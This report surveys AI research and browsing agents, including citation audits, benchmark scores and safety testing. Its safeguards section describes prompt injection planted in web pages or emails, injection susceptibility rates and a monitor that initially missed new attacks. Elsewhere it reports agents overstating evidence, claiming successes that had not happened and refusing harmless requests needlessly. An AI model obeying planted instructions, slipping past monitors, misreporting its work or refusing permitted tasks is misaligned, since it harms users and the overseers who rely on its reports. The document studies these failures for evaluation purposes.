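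Haas and Basu Mallick also introduced DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of 900 tasks in 17 fields. Each step in a task depends on the one before. Most tests of this kind require only one fact, but DeepSearchQA requires a complete set of answers, so an agent loses marks for omissions as well as errors. Google's agent scored 66.1%, and it did better when allowed more searches and more reasoning.

*Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced two versions of Google's Deep Research agent in April 2026, both based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The standard version favours speed and low cost, for use while someone is waiting. Deep Research Max spends more computing time on searching and refining the report, and suits jobs such as preparing a company analysis overnight. Both can draw on private data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and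 data. Developers can also turn off web access so that the agent searches only their own material. Google reported higher benchmark scores for Max, but The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* advised caution because the company had not presented the figures transparently. These were still the versions listed in Google's developer guide in autumn 2026.

The contrast between using one model and using many has faded somewhat, because Google added more of the training that OpenAI favoured and OpenAI adopted parallel agents in another part of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Pro gained the ability to assign different parts of a task to several agents at once in October 2026. A developer can combine the two approaches by training a model end to end and then running several copies of it.

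### What the systems could not do in early 2025

None of these early systems could operate a website the way a person does. Tobin told Sequoia Capital in February 2025 that deep research and Operator were "pretty disconnected", though he expected a future agent to combine their abilities.

OpenAI lists clicking and scrolling among the skills that deep research learned, but it did not publish the browser's commands. These terms probably meant much the same as in WebGPT, where clicking opened a link and scrolling moved through the text of a page. OpenAI added a visual browser only in July 2025, as part of ChatGPT agent.

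**Filters and forms.** A text browser can follow a filter built as an ordinary link, but it can't drag a price slider, pick dates from a pop-up calendar or press a button that exists only within a program running on the page. Deep research had no easy way around these controls, because OpenAI's rule against composing web addresses kept it from writing the filter settings into one, and its Python programs had no internet connection with which to submit a form.

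One of the summaries in the *Scientific Reports* run mentions "advanced search filters" on the journal's site. The record shows only searches and page visits, so it is unclear whether the model used the filters or only considered them. The outside testers OpenAI had asked to probe the system noticed that its reasoning sometimes referred to tools it did not have.

A user who subscribed to a newspaper archive could download articles and attach them, but deep research could not log in and search the archive itself. By June 2025, Anthropic's Research had partly solved this by searching Google Workspace (Google's office services) and other services that the user had connected. This would not help with a site that offered only a login page.

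One of OpenAI's suggested uses for deep research was a personalised report on the best commuter bike. The system could compare the bikes, cite the reviews and link to a shop, but the user had to make the purchase. Google and Anthropic likewise described systems that searched, read and wrote.

### OpenAI's changes up to March 2026

Deep research needed so much computing power that OpenAI initially offered it only to subscribers on Pro, its most expensive individual plan, with up to 100 requests a month. In April 2025 OpenAI added a lighter version based on a smaller model, o4-mini. Pro users then had 250 requests a month, those on the cheaper Plus plan had 25, and free users had five. Anyone who used up their allowance of the full version moved automatically to the lighter one.

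In July 2025, users could get the visual browser by choosing agent mode, while the original deep research remained a separate menu option. The larger revision, on 10 February 2026, let users connect deep research to apps, or to any data source that used MCP, and restrict its web searches to sites they trusted. They could also edit a research plan before the work began, as Google's users had been able to do since 2024, and redirect the research while it was running.

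App connections let deep research systems read much of the material that logins had blocked, so a report could draw on a company's internal documents as well as the public web. But the same model then reads both private material and strangers' web pages, which makes prompt injection more dangerous.

Restricting the sites addressed a different weakness. OpenAI had admitted at launch that deep research could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour. When users choose the sites, they make some of that judgement themselves. This works well for someone who already knows the good sources, such as a lawyer who wants only court websites. It is less useful for a newcomer to a subject, who also wants the system to find the good sources.

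On 19 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the "legacy deep research mode" on 26 March. The current version would continue unchanged, and users would keep their old conversations and reports. The legacy mode was presumably the version from before the February revision. OpenAI did not say which model it used, so it is unclear whether the early version of o3 from February 2025 was still in use.

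By then some of deep research's features were also available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released on 5 March, could show a plan at the start and accept corrections while it worked, and OpenAI said the model was better at web research on highly specific questions.

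## How often the claims and citations in research reports hold up

As of late 2026, AI research systems still often draw firmer conclusions than their sources support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined about 5,700 conclusions in reports from seven systems. The best systems went materially beyond their evidence in roughly a quarter of their conclusions, and the worst did so in about nine out of ten.

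### Conclusions that go beyond their evidence

The three researchers, from New York University, call this problem smoothing, meaning that a report turns mixed or conditional evidence into one confident statement. They took 125 questions from four existing sets of research tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 answered the questions using an ordinary web search tool. The test also included Gemini Deep Research, the only commercial deep research product, and two open-source systems, DR Tulu and QUEST.

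A language model first picked out each report's main conclusions. One agent then searched the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, while another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model compared the conclusion with everything they had found and gave it a score from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. These are the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets:

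| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

This is partly because the models had read very little of what they cited. Luna opened only 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily leave out a qualification from the body of an article.

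The researchers then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving the models only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

The exact percentages depend on the judge model. When two people scored 73 of the claims, one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the systems than for estimating how often a human reader would object.

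### Four ways a citation can fail

Smoothing is hard to spot because the source exists and usually supports part of the claim. The crudest failure is citing a source that does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses from reports written in 2025. They classed an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, OpenAI's deep research had invented 3.5% of its addresses and Gemini's 13.3%. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

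*OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of biomedical research agents, found that the model GLM-5.1 made up registration numbers for clinical trials, apparently from memory. But invented sources were rare overall, at about 0.7% of 4,863 citations. It was much more common for a real source not to support the claim it was cited for, which happened in 15.9% of the citations to real sources.

This second kind of failure takes longer to catch, because the reader has to open the source and understand it. Singha Roy and colleagues found a report claiming that federated distillation, a way for institutions to train a model together without pooling their data, "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the evidence the researchers collected from the cited documents, performance still falls as the data become more different, and privacy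 attacks remain possible.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors through three open-source systems that divide research among several agents. They compared sampled sentences with the material each agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

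About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with its lead agent, which writes the report. Roughly 31% of the lead agent's errors were claims that the material it had did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, rose by about five percentage points after Hirsch and colleagues told the lead agent to avoid uncited information and replaced other agents' notes with extracts from the sources. Anthropic's Research also passes condensed findings to a lead agent, but the researchers did not test it.

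A citation can also be accurate but point to a weak source. Rao and colleagues found that Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations on questions written by experts in 32 fields, compared with less than 1% for the other two models. A Reddit post may be right, but citing it the same way as a medical journal hides the difference in reliability. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the researchers generated documents arguing for conclusions they had confirmed to be false. According to Singha Roy and colleagues' summary of the result, a single misleading document can be enough to put a false conclusion into the final report.

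A report can be one-sided even if every statement in it is true. One report in the smoothing study compared two ways of building image generators and concluded that the approach based on "tokens" looked more promising than the one based on Stable Diffusion. One of its sources, the paper on a token-based model called Emu3, reports that people preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but also that Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. A reader who checked only the favourable result would find nothing wrong with the citation.

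### Calculating citation precision and coverage

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model, by default GPT-5, divided each answer into statements and judged whether each listed source supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgments in all.

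Their worked example is an answer with seven statements and five sources:

| Statement | Source cited | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Neither does |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No, although another listed source does |
| 7 | None | – |

Precision is the share of citations that support their statements. Four of the seven citations do, so precision is 4/7, or 57%.

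Coverage compares those four good citations with all the good citations the answer could have included. For example, source 4 also supports statement 1, but the answer does not cite it there. The full answer has ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, so coverage is 4/10, or 40%. Low coverage is not always a fault, because a statement with one good citation may not need a second. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the two measures citation accuracy and citation thoroughness.

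Counting statements would give yet another figure, 67%, because four of the six statements with citations have at least one supporting citation. Anyone comparing audits therefore has to check what each percentage measures.

The deep research products, including Microsoft's Copilot in its "Think Deeper" mode, had these results in August 2025:

| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements without support | Precision | Coverage |
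|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

An answer counted as one-sided if it had no statements supporting the position in the question or none opposing it. OpenAI's system did best on every measure here but still gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions.

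Some of the other figures are puzzling. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's precision as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. It is also hard to see how more than half of Perplexity's citations could be sound if its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had measured precision a few months earlier, using 100 tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. A Gemini model matched each statement to its cited page, removed duplicates and judged whether the page supported the statement. Precision was 78.0% for OpenAI, 81.4% for Gemini and 90.2% for Perplexity.

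OpenAI's citation precision was almost the same in both audits, but it ranked highest of the five products in *DeepTRACE* and lowest of the four deep research products that Du and colleagues tested. The audits used different questions, judges and counting rules, and the products may have changed between them. About a fifth of OpenAI's citations seem to have failed in 2025, but the two audits' results for Gemini and Perplexity differ too much to support a similar estimate.

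### The difficulty of grading a long report

A test question with a known answer is easy to mark, but a report on a complex subject has no single correct version. Du and colleagues found that a model judging reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks. They therefore had it score each report alongside a reference report and calculated

final score = report's score / (report's score + reference's score),

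so a report exactly as good as the reference gets 50%. Gemini came first with 48.9%, just ahead of OpenAI with 47.0%. But the reference reports had also come from Gemini Deep Research, and the judge was a Gemini model. Du and colleagues found that the scores correlated strongly with those of human experts, which is reassuring, though a reference from another company would have removed an obvious source of doubt.

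People also struggle to check these reports. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that a report can contain hundreds of claims and that checking just one can take hours. They asked doctoral-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The researchers had made four-fifths of the hidden claims unsupported by planting errors in them, so the specialists must have missed many errors.

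Human reviewers' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable checking agents. People may therefore be better at settling a specific dispute than at finding errors on their own.

Huang and colleagues also argue that checking claims against their citations is not enough, because a report whose citations all support its claims could still be wrong if the sources are outdated, disputed or unrepresentative.

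Reports contain so many claims that auditors almost have to use language models as judges, and the judges' reliability depends heavily on the question. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, the judge agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports when deciding whether a report had adopted one particular false conclusion. Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judge models agreed with people on 80% to 95% of such decisions. Hirsch and colleagues, whose judge also had to identify the type of error, found 76% agreement on 50 sentences. For *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between the judge and people was 0.62, which the researchers called moderate.

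Models and people agree least when judging overall quality. In a small test of ten pairs of research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model's choice of the better report matched an individual expert's 68% of the time. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that people found 97.5% of a judge's scores reasonable, but they had seen the scores and the judge's reasoning before they answered. Accepting a reasonable score is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

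Asking the same judge again doesn't solve the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compared 21 judge models, describes some that gave consistent verdicts but had a severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers influenced their choice.

### Whether OpenAI's early problems have improved

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it warned that the system could invent facts and draw incorrect inferences. It also said the system might confuse rumour with authoritative information and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. According to OpenAI's internal tests, deep research invented facts less often than the company's existing ChatGPT models did. OpenAI expected all these problems to "quickly improve with more usage and time."

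Working links are the clearest sign of progress. Rao and colleagues found that 10.1% of the links in OpenAI's 2025 reports did not open, although about two-thirds of these pointed to pages that had once existed. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues found only one dead link among 2,159 from the newer GPT-5.4. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to check their own links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

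Newer models show less sign of progress in citing sources that support their claims. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC ran 14 models in their own research agent, which allows a comparison of older and newer versions. Their judge found support for 58.8% of GPT-5.2's cited claims and 47.7% of GPT-5.4's. The figure fell from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% for Opus 4.6, but rose from 51.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

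These figures may exaggerate the errors. If a passage had a citation only at the end, the researchers' software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover. The samples may also be small. The researchers list 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30.

Onweller and colleagues also found that more searching made the citations less accurate. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. In OpenAI's launch tests, however, deep research passed more tasks when it could make more tool calls. Both results can be true, since a longer search may find the answer but also fill the report with details that the model attributes to the wrong page.

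It is harder to say whether the other two problems have improved. The tests with planted documents suggest that research systems in general still have trouble recognising unreliable sources in 2026. On uncertainty, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna smoothed their conclusions less than the other systems, but Singha Roy and colleagues did not test the original deep research. Without the same test on the old and new systems, these audits can't show how much OpenAI has improved.

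### Errors that lead to actions

A user can correct a mistaken report before relying on it, as in the earlier hotel example, but an assistant that also fills in forms can act on the error before anyone reads the report. For instance, it might see "free cancellation" in a search excerpt and book the room without opening the full page, where the terms exclude the user's dates.

Actions also tolerate fewer errors than reports do. A report with one wrong sentence in twenty may still be useful, but a booking needs the right hotel, room, dates, price and cancellation terms. If each of those five facts independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

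The contrast may be less sharp than this, for two reasons. Readers are an imperfect safeguard, as the specialists in *DeepFact* showed, and many users will not check the citations at all. The website may also reveal the assistant's mistake, for example by showing the real cancellation terms at checkout, and the agent may ask the user to confirm before it pays.

This is an argument about a risk that none of these audits measures, because they all grade text. Researchers could measure it directly using working copies of websites, like those in WebArena. They could place a misleading page among an agent's sources, ask the agent to research and complete a purchase, and count how often the false claim led to the wrong order.

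## Operator, an agent that works websites through the screen

OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025, ten days before it released deep research. Operator worked in a remote browser that the user could watch and take over at any point. Its model, the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), was a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to use a screen, a mouse pointer and a keyboard.

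### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks Operator to book a restaurant table for Friday. The software adds a screenshot of the browser to the model's prompt. The model writes its reasoning about what is on the screen and what to do next, followed by an action, such as a click on the date field. The software carries out the click with a virtual mouse, takes another screenshot, and the loop repeats. If a calendar has opened, the model can click on Friday, but if a cookie notice has covered the page, it has to close the notice first.

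Each click needs an exact position. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its own model, Claude, finds this position by counting how many pixels the cursor has to move vertically or horizontally.

Software more often uses a website's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the site's owner provides for other programs. But every API is different and many sites don't have one, so an agent that relied on APIs would need a separate connection to each site. Almost every site has pages made for people, and Operator could use those without site-specific code because it worked from pixels.

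Screenshots also show a page's layout, which a text version can lose. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier agent with screenshots and with text. The agent completed 59.1% of tasks with screenshots that had numbered boxes drawn around the links and buttons, and 40.1% with a text outline of each page. The outline worked about as well as the screenshots on sites that are mostly text, such as GitHub. Operator's model used screenshots without the numbered boxes.

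The drawback is that the model has to read every character from a picture. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, it had to find the genome of an Ebola strain in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never got the letters right. It made similar mistakes with access keys and Bitcoin addresses, because it almost always tried to read them off the screen when it could have copied and pasted them.

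OpenAI has published only an outline of the training, which combined supervised and reinforcement learning. The data included public datasets, pages collected from the web, and demonstrations by people solving tasks on a computer. The system card does not give the number of demonstrations or describe the tasks OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

### The launch scores

OpenAI reported results on three tests:

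| Test | What the agent has to do | Operator's model | Best earlier screen-based agent | Best earlier web-only agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Use the programs on a whole computer | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | Work on copies of websites | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | Work on 15 live websites | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

OSWorld tasks include office jobs such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the grader checks only the computer's final state, and about 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible. The launch score is now mainly of historical interest, since Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 as having reached 86.0% on a revised version of the test by August 2026.

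Operator's model scored far higher than earlier agents that worked through the screen, but it beat the best web-only agent by only one point on WebArena and tied it on WebVoyager. It was more impressive that one general method could match agents built for the web and also operate a desktop computer.

OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) shows that the WebArena prompts gave the model tips for each site, such as where to find sales reports in the online store's administration pages. The model had one attempt at each task, normally with a limit of 200 steps. The WebArena prompts also told it not to ask the user questions, and the OSWorld prompt included "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." Both scores therefore measure the model's performance without the pauses that Operator's users would encounter.

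### Earlier agents from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had released a similar feature, computer use, in public beta on 22 October 2024. It also worked from screenshots, but developers had to supply the computer and the surrounding software, whereas Operator was a finished product with its own browser. PPC Land's *Claude introduces computer use capability in public beta* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. According to TechRepublic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*, the model could miss brief notifications between screenshots, and during one coding demonstration it stopped the task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

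Google followed in December 2024 with Project Mariner, which it initially offered to a small group of users. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists its WebVoyager score as 83.5%, or 90.5% with tree search, in which an agent explores several possible sequences of actions. The higher score exceeds Operator's 87%, but the two companies had removed different outdated tasks from the test. Tree search is easier to use for finding information than for making purchases, because an agent can leave a page and try another but can't always cancel an order.

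### Why WebVoyager flatters an agent

OpenAI itself noted that most WebVoyager tasks are relatively simple. The benchmark started with some rewritten tasks from *Mind2Web*, and GPT-4 Turbo was used to generate more. It leaves out websites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, which excludes many of the things people do with their own accounts.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) showed in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the WebVoyager test requires little website operation. They built a simple agent that could search Google and open a result but do nothing else on the site, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The tasks it solved were essentially research tasks, which a text browser like WebGPT's could in principle have handled.

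The wording of some tasks hides this. One asks the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, but Akkil and colleagues point out that the intended task is only to find one. An agent can therefore score well on WebVoyager without showing that it can complete a booking.

The grading was also lenient. OpenAI used the benchmark's automatic method, in which GPT-4o judged whether the model had succeeded. The original judge had agreed with people 85.3% of the time in tests by He and colleagues. But when Xue and colleagues used the method to grade Operator on their own tasks, GPT-4o agreed with people only 76.7% of the time. A common error was accepting an agent's final message when it described a success that had not happened.

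Xue and colleagues' own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. It draws heavily on tasks that people wrote for *Mind2Web*. The researchers told the agents not to use Google, and at least two people judged each attempt. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, a newer version of Claude computer use completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed around 30%. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample.

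Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks, which a person could finish in five steps or fewer. All six agents did worse on longer tasks. Their average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks, and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard.

The 61.3% is a better guide to ordinary use than the 87%, but it isn't exact. The benchmark leaves out websites with strong protection against bots, where Operator would probably have done worse. On the other hand, a real user could let Operator search Google or could help it when it got stuck.

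Akkil and colleagues obtained a similar figure with their revised version of WebVoyager. Operator completed 68.6% of the 535 tasks, ranging from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. Stricter grading explains only part of the difference from OpenAI's 87%, because the researchers also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and counted an answer from the wrong website as a failure. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which develops a competing web agent. Still, two separate groups using human judges found that Operator failed about a third of its tasks.

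Newer models running in general-purpose agent software did not necessarily outperform Operator. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best combination, GPT-5 with the SeeAct software, completed 42.3% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. This lower score suggests that Operator's special training mattered, although changes to the live sites or differences in grading could also explain part of the gap.

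### How small errors add up

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 98% per step, the chance of completing thirty steps is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
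| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A small improvement per step can therefore make a large difference to the whole task. Increasing the success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises the chance of completing a thirty-step task from 55% to 74%.

Real steps are not independent, however. Mistakes tend to cluster on particular websites and controls, as OpenAI's own trials of Operator suggest:

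| Task | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Make a shopping list in Todoist | 10 |
| Make a playlist of 1990s songs on Spotify | 10 |
| Find a London concert hall, with exact hours and a hint to check the filters | 8 |
| Find the same concert hall without the end time or the hint | 3 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |
| Find a suitable Seattle townhouse on Redfin | 3 |

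The model made the Todoist list correctly every time but failed with the text editor in six out of ten attempts. When errors are concentrated on certain sites like this, an agent completes more long tasks than it would if the same errors were spread evenly. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of all websites and 96% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 98%. It completes every thirty-step task on the easy sites and 29% of those on the difficult ones, or about 65% overall. With evenly spread errors, it would complete 55%.

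One mistake can also cause more. In OpenAI's programming tests, the model sometimes made an editing error and then spent the rest of its time trying to repair the damage. In the simple formula, the first mistake already ruins the task, so further mistakes make no difference. They matter for a real agent because it might have recovered from the first one.

Recovery is what the formula leaves out. Let c be the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs. The probability of success then becomes

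(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and repairs half its mistakes completes 74% of thirty-step tasks. If it repairs four-fifths of them, it completes 89%. These figures still assume that the steps are independent, but they show why self-correction can help as much as more accurate clicking.

Xue and colleagues observed Operator correcting itself by rechecking the user's requirements and adding filters it had missed. OpenAI also found that the model's OSWorld score rose when it was allowed more steps. A higher limit can help because an agent can use some of the extra steps to undo mistakes, even though each step adds another chance of failure.

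Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and some difficult tasks took up to 44 minutes. Its failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as its successful ones, but extra steps don't help when an agent keeps repeating the same action.

An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. *Agent-E* (2024), a study of an earlier agent from Emergence AI, reports how often the agent recognised its own failures. On GitHub, the agent failed 17.1% of its tasks and recognised about seven in ten of those failures. On Booking.com, it failed 72.7% and recognised only about one in sixteen.

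Xue and colleagues attributed 57.7% of Operator's errors to incorrect or missing filters and sorting, and found that it often overlooked limits on numbers and dates. It may have struggled with filters because these mistakes are hard to see in a screenshot. If a menu fails to open, the next screenshot shows that it is still closed, but a list of hotels for the wrong weekend looks just like a list for the right one.

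Self-correction also works only on mistakes the agent can undo. The agent can change the wrong dates in a booking form, but noticing a mistake won't undo an email sent to the wrong person.

### Safeguards and their test results

OpenAI measured such mistakes before adding safeguards. It gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious:

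- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It removed labels from many emails at once, on two occasions.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for the user's approval in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that asking for approval reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

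That estimate seems to depend on attentive users. If Operator asks for confirmation 92% of the time, confirmations can prevent at most 92% of the errors, assuming errors are equally likely whether or not it asks. A 90% reduction would require users to catch almost every mistake it showed them. They would probably notice the wrong dish in a food order, but a wrong date on a medication reminder is easier to approve by accident.

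On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator used a watch mode that paused it if the user became inactive or left the page. This let the user see a mistake as it happened, but removed much of the convenience of handing over the task.

OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as deciding on a job application. Operator refused 94% of these tasks in OpenAI's artificially generated test. It also refused 97% of requests for illicit activities. OpenAI blocked its access to many gambling sites and to shops selling drugs or guns.

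This caution led Operator to refuse some requests needlessly. On OpenAI's standard test for ChatGPT, it avoided such refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

A website could also be dangerous because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the model in a page or email. OpenAI collected 31 situations in which earlier versions of the model had followed such instructions. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding warnings to its standing instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final version was susceptible in 23%.

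These percentages don't measure how often an attack would succeed on the ordinary web, because OpenAI chose cases that had fooled its models before. OpenAI also said that not every case was a real concern. Human reviewers found one real concern in the final version's results, and a separate monitoring model caught it.

The monitor examined the screen and paused Operator if it suspected an attack. It detected 99% of 77 attempts, missing one borderline case, and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. However, its detection rate had been 79% until OpenAI updated it in response to new attacks that testers had found. The update took only one day, but the 99% partly reflects attacks OpenAI already knew about, so a new kind of attack might have got through until someone reported it.

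Concern about prompt injection had delayed Operator's launch, according to The Decoder. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3. OpenAI (2025) reported in an addendum to its o3 system card that the new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the required cases, including every financial transaction in the test. Its susceptibility to the prompt injection test fell slightly, from 23% to 20%. Needless refusals fell more, from 30% to 13% on a test of tasks for agents.

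### Reading, analysis and reports

Operator could look up a fact or summarise a few pages. In one of OpenAI's trials, it compared black, brown and polar bears using pages on *Britannica*, and succeeded in all ten attempts. But OpenAI acknowledged in July 2025 that Operator could not do deep analysis or write detailed reports.

The visual browser is probably part of the reason. A screenshot contains only what fits on the screen, so reading a long article means scrolling and taking more screenshots. Reading fifty articles of ten screens each would take about 500 screenshots, well beyond the 200 steps OpenAI normally allowed in its launch tests. A text browser can give a model much longer passages at once, and the model doesn't have to recognise letters in a picture.

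Training and tools probably mattered too. OpenAI had trained deep research on tasks that required full reports and had given it Python for calculations. The published account of Operator's training describes screen control, reasoning and error correction, but does not mention practice in writing reports. Even after the change in May, when both products used versions of o3, Operator still had no built-in way to run code.

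Many of the requests people gave Operator were better suited to deep research, though OpenAI did not publish a percentage. Users had to choose a product before they knew how much reading or clicking a task would involve, and if it needed a lot of both, neither product could do the whole task well.

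## What ChatGPT agent gained in capability by joining the two

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 so that one system could both research the web and act on it. Isa Fulford of the deep research team and Casey Chu of the Operator team explained the decision in a Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, alongside their colleague Edward Sun. Chu said Operator's users had often typed requests such as "Research this trip for me, then book it." Fulford said deep research's users often asked for access to subscription sources, which Operator could reach after a login.

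### Several tools on one computer

ChatGPT agent used a single new model, which OpenAI places in the same family as o3. The model had these tools:

| Tool | Main use |
|---|---|
| Text browser | Searching and reading long pages quickly |
| Visual browser | Clicking, typing, scrolling and looking at images |
| Terminal, a window for typed commands | Running code, analysing files, making spreadsheets and slides |
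| Connectors | Reading the user's accounts in services such as Gmail |
| Image generator | Making pictures, for example for slides |

The browsers and the terminal ran on one virtual computer (a computer simulated in software) and shared its files. In an example from OpenAI, the model downloads a file from a website, changes it with a terminal command, and views the result in the visual browser. With separate products, the user would have had to download the file from one and upload it to the other.

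The model could also use what it had read when it acted on a website. If the text browser showed that a hotel gave no refunds, the model could skip that hotel when it opened the booking site.

ChatGPT agent could work on a task for much longer than Operator typically did. Chu described a run that took an hour, and Sun said the model could work beyond the limit of its context window by keeping a record of what it had done. The user could interrupt to add a forgotten requirement, such as only blue sneakers, and the model would continue from where it left off.

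### How the model learned to choose a tool

Sun told Sequoia Capital that the team trained the model with the same reinforcement learning technique used for o1. They gave the model all the tools on one virtual machine, set it hard tasks that required them, and rewarded it for finishing correctly and efficiently. Nobody wrote rules for choosing between the browsers. "We don't really tell it when to use what tool," Chu said.

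The model probably learned much of this from the reward for efficiency. Reading long articles through screenshots takes many steps, so a model that always used the visual browser would finish slowly and score worse. But a model that used only the text browser would fail whenever the necessary information appeared only after a click.

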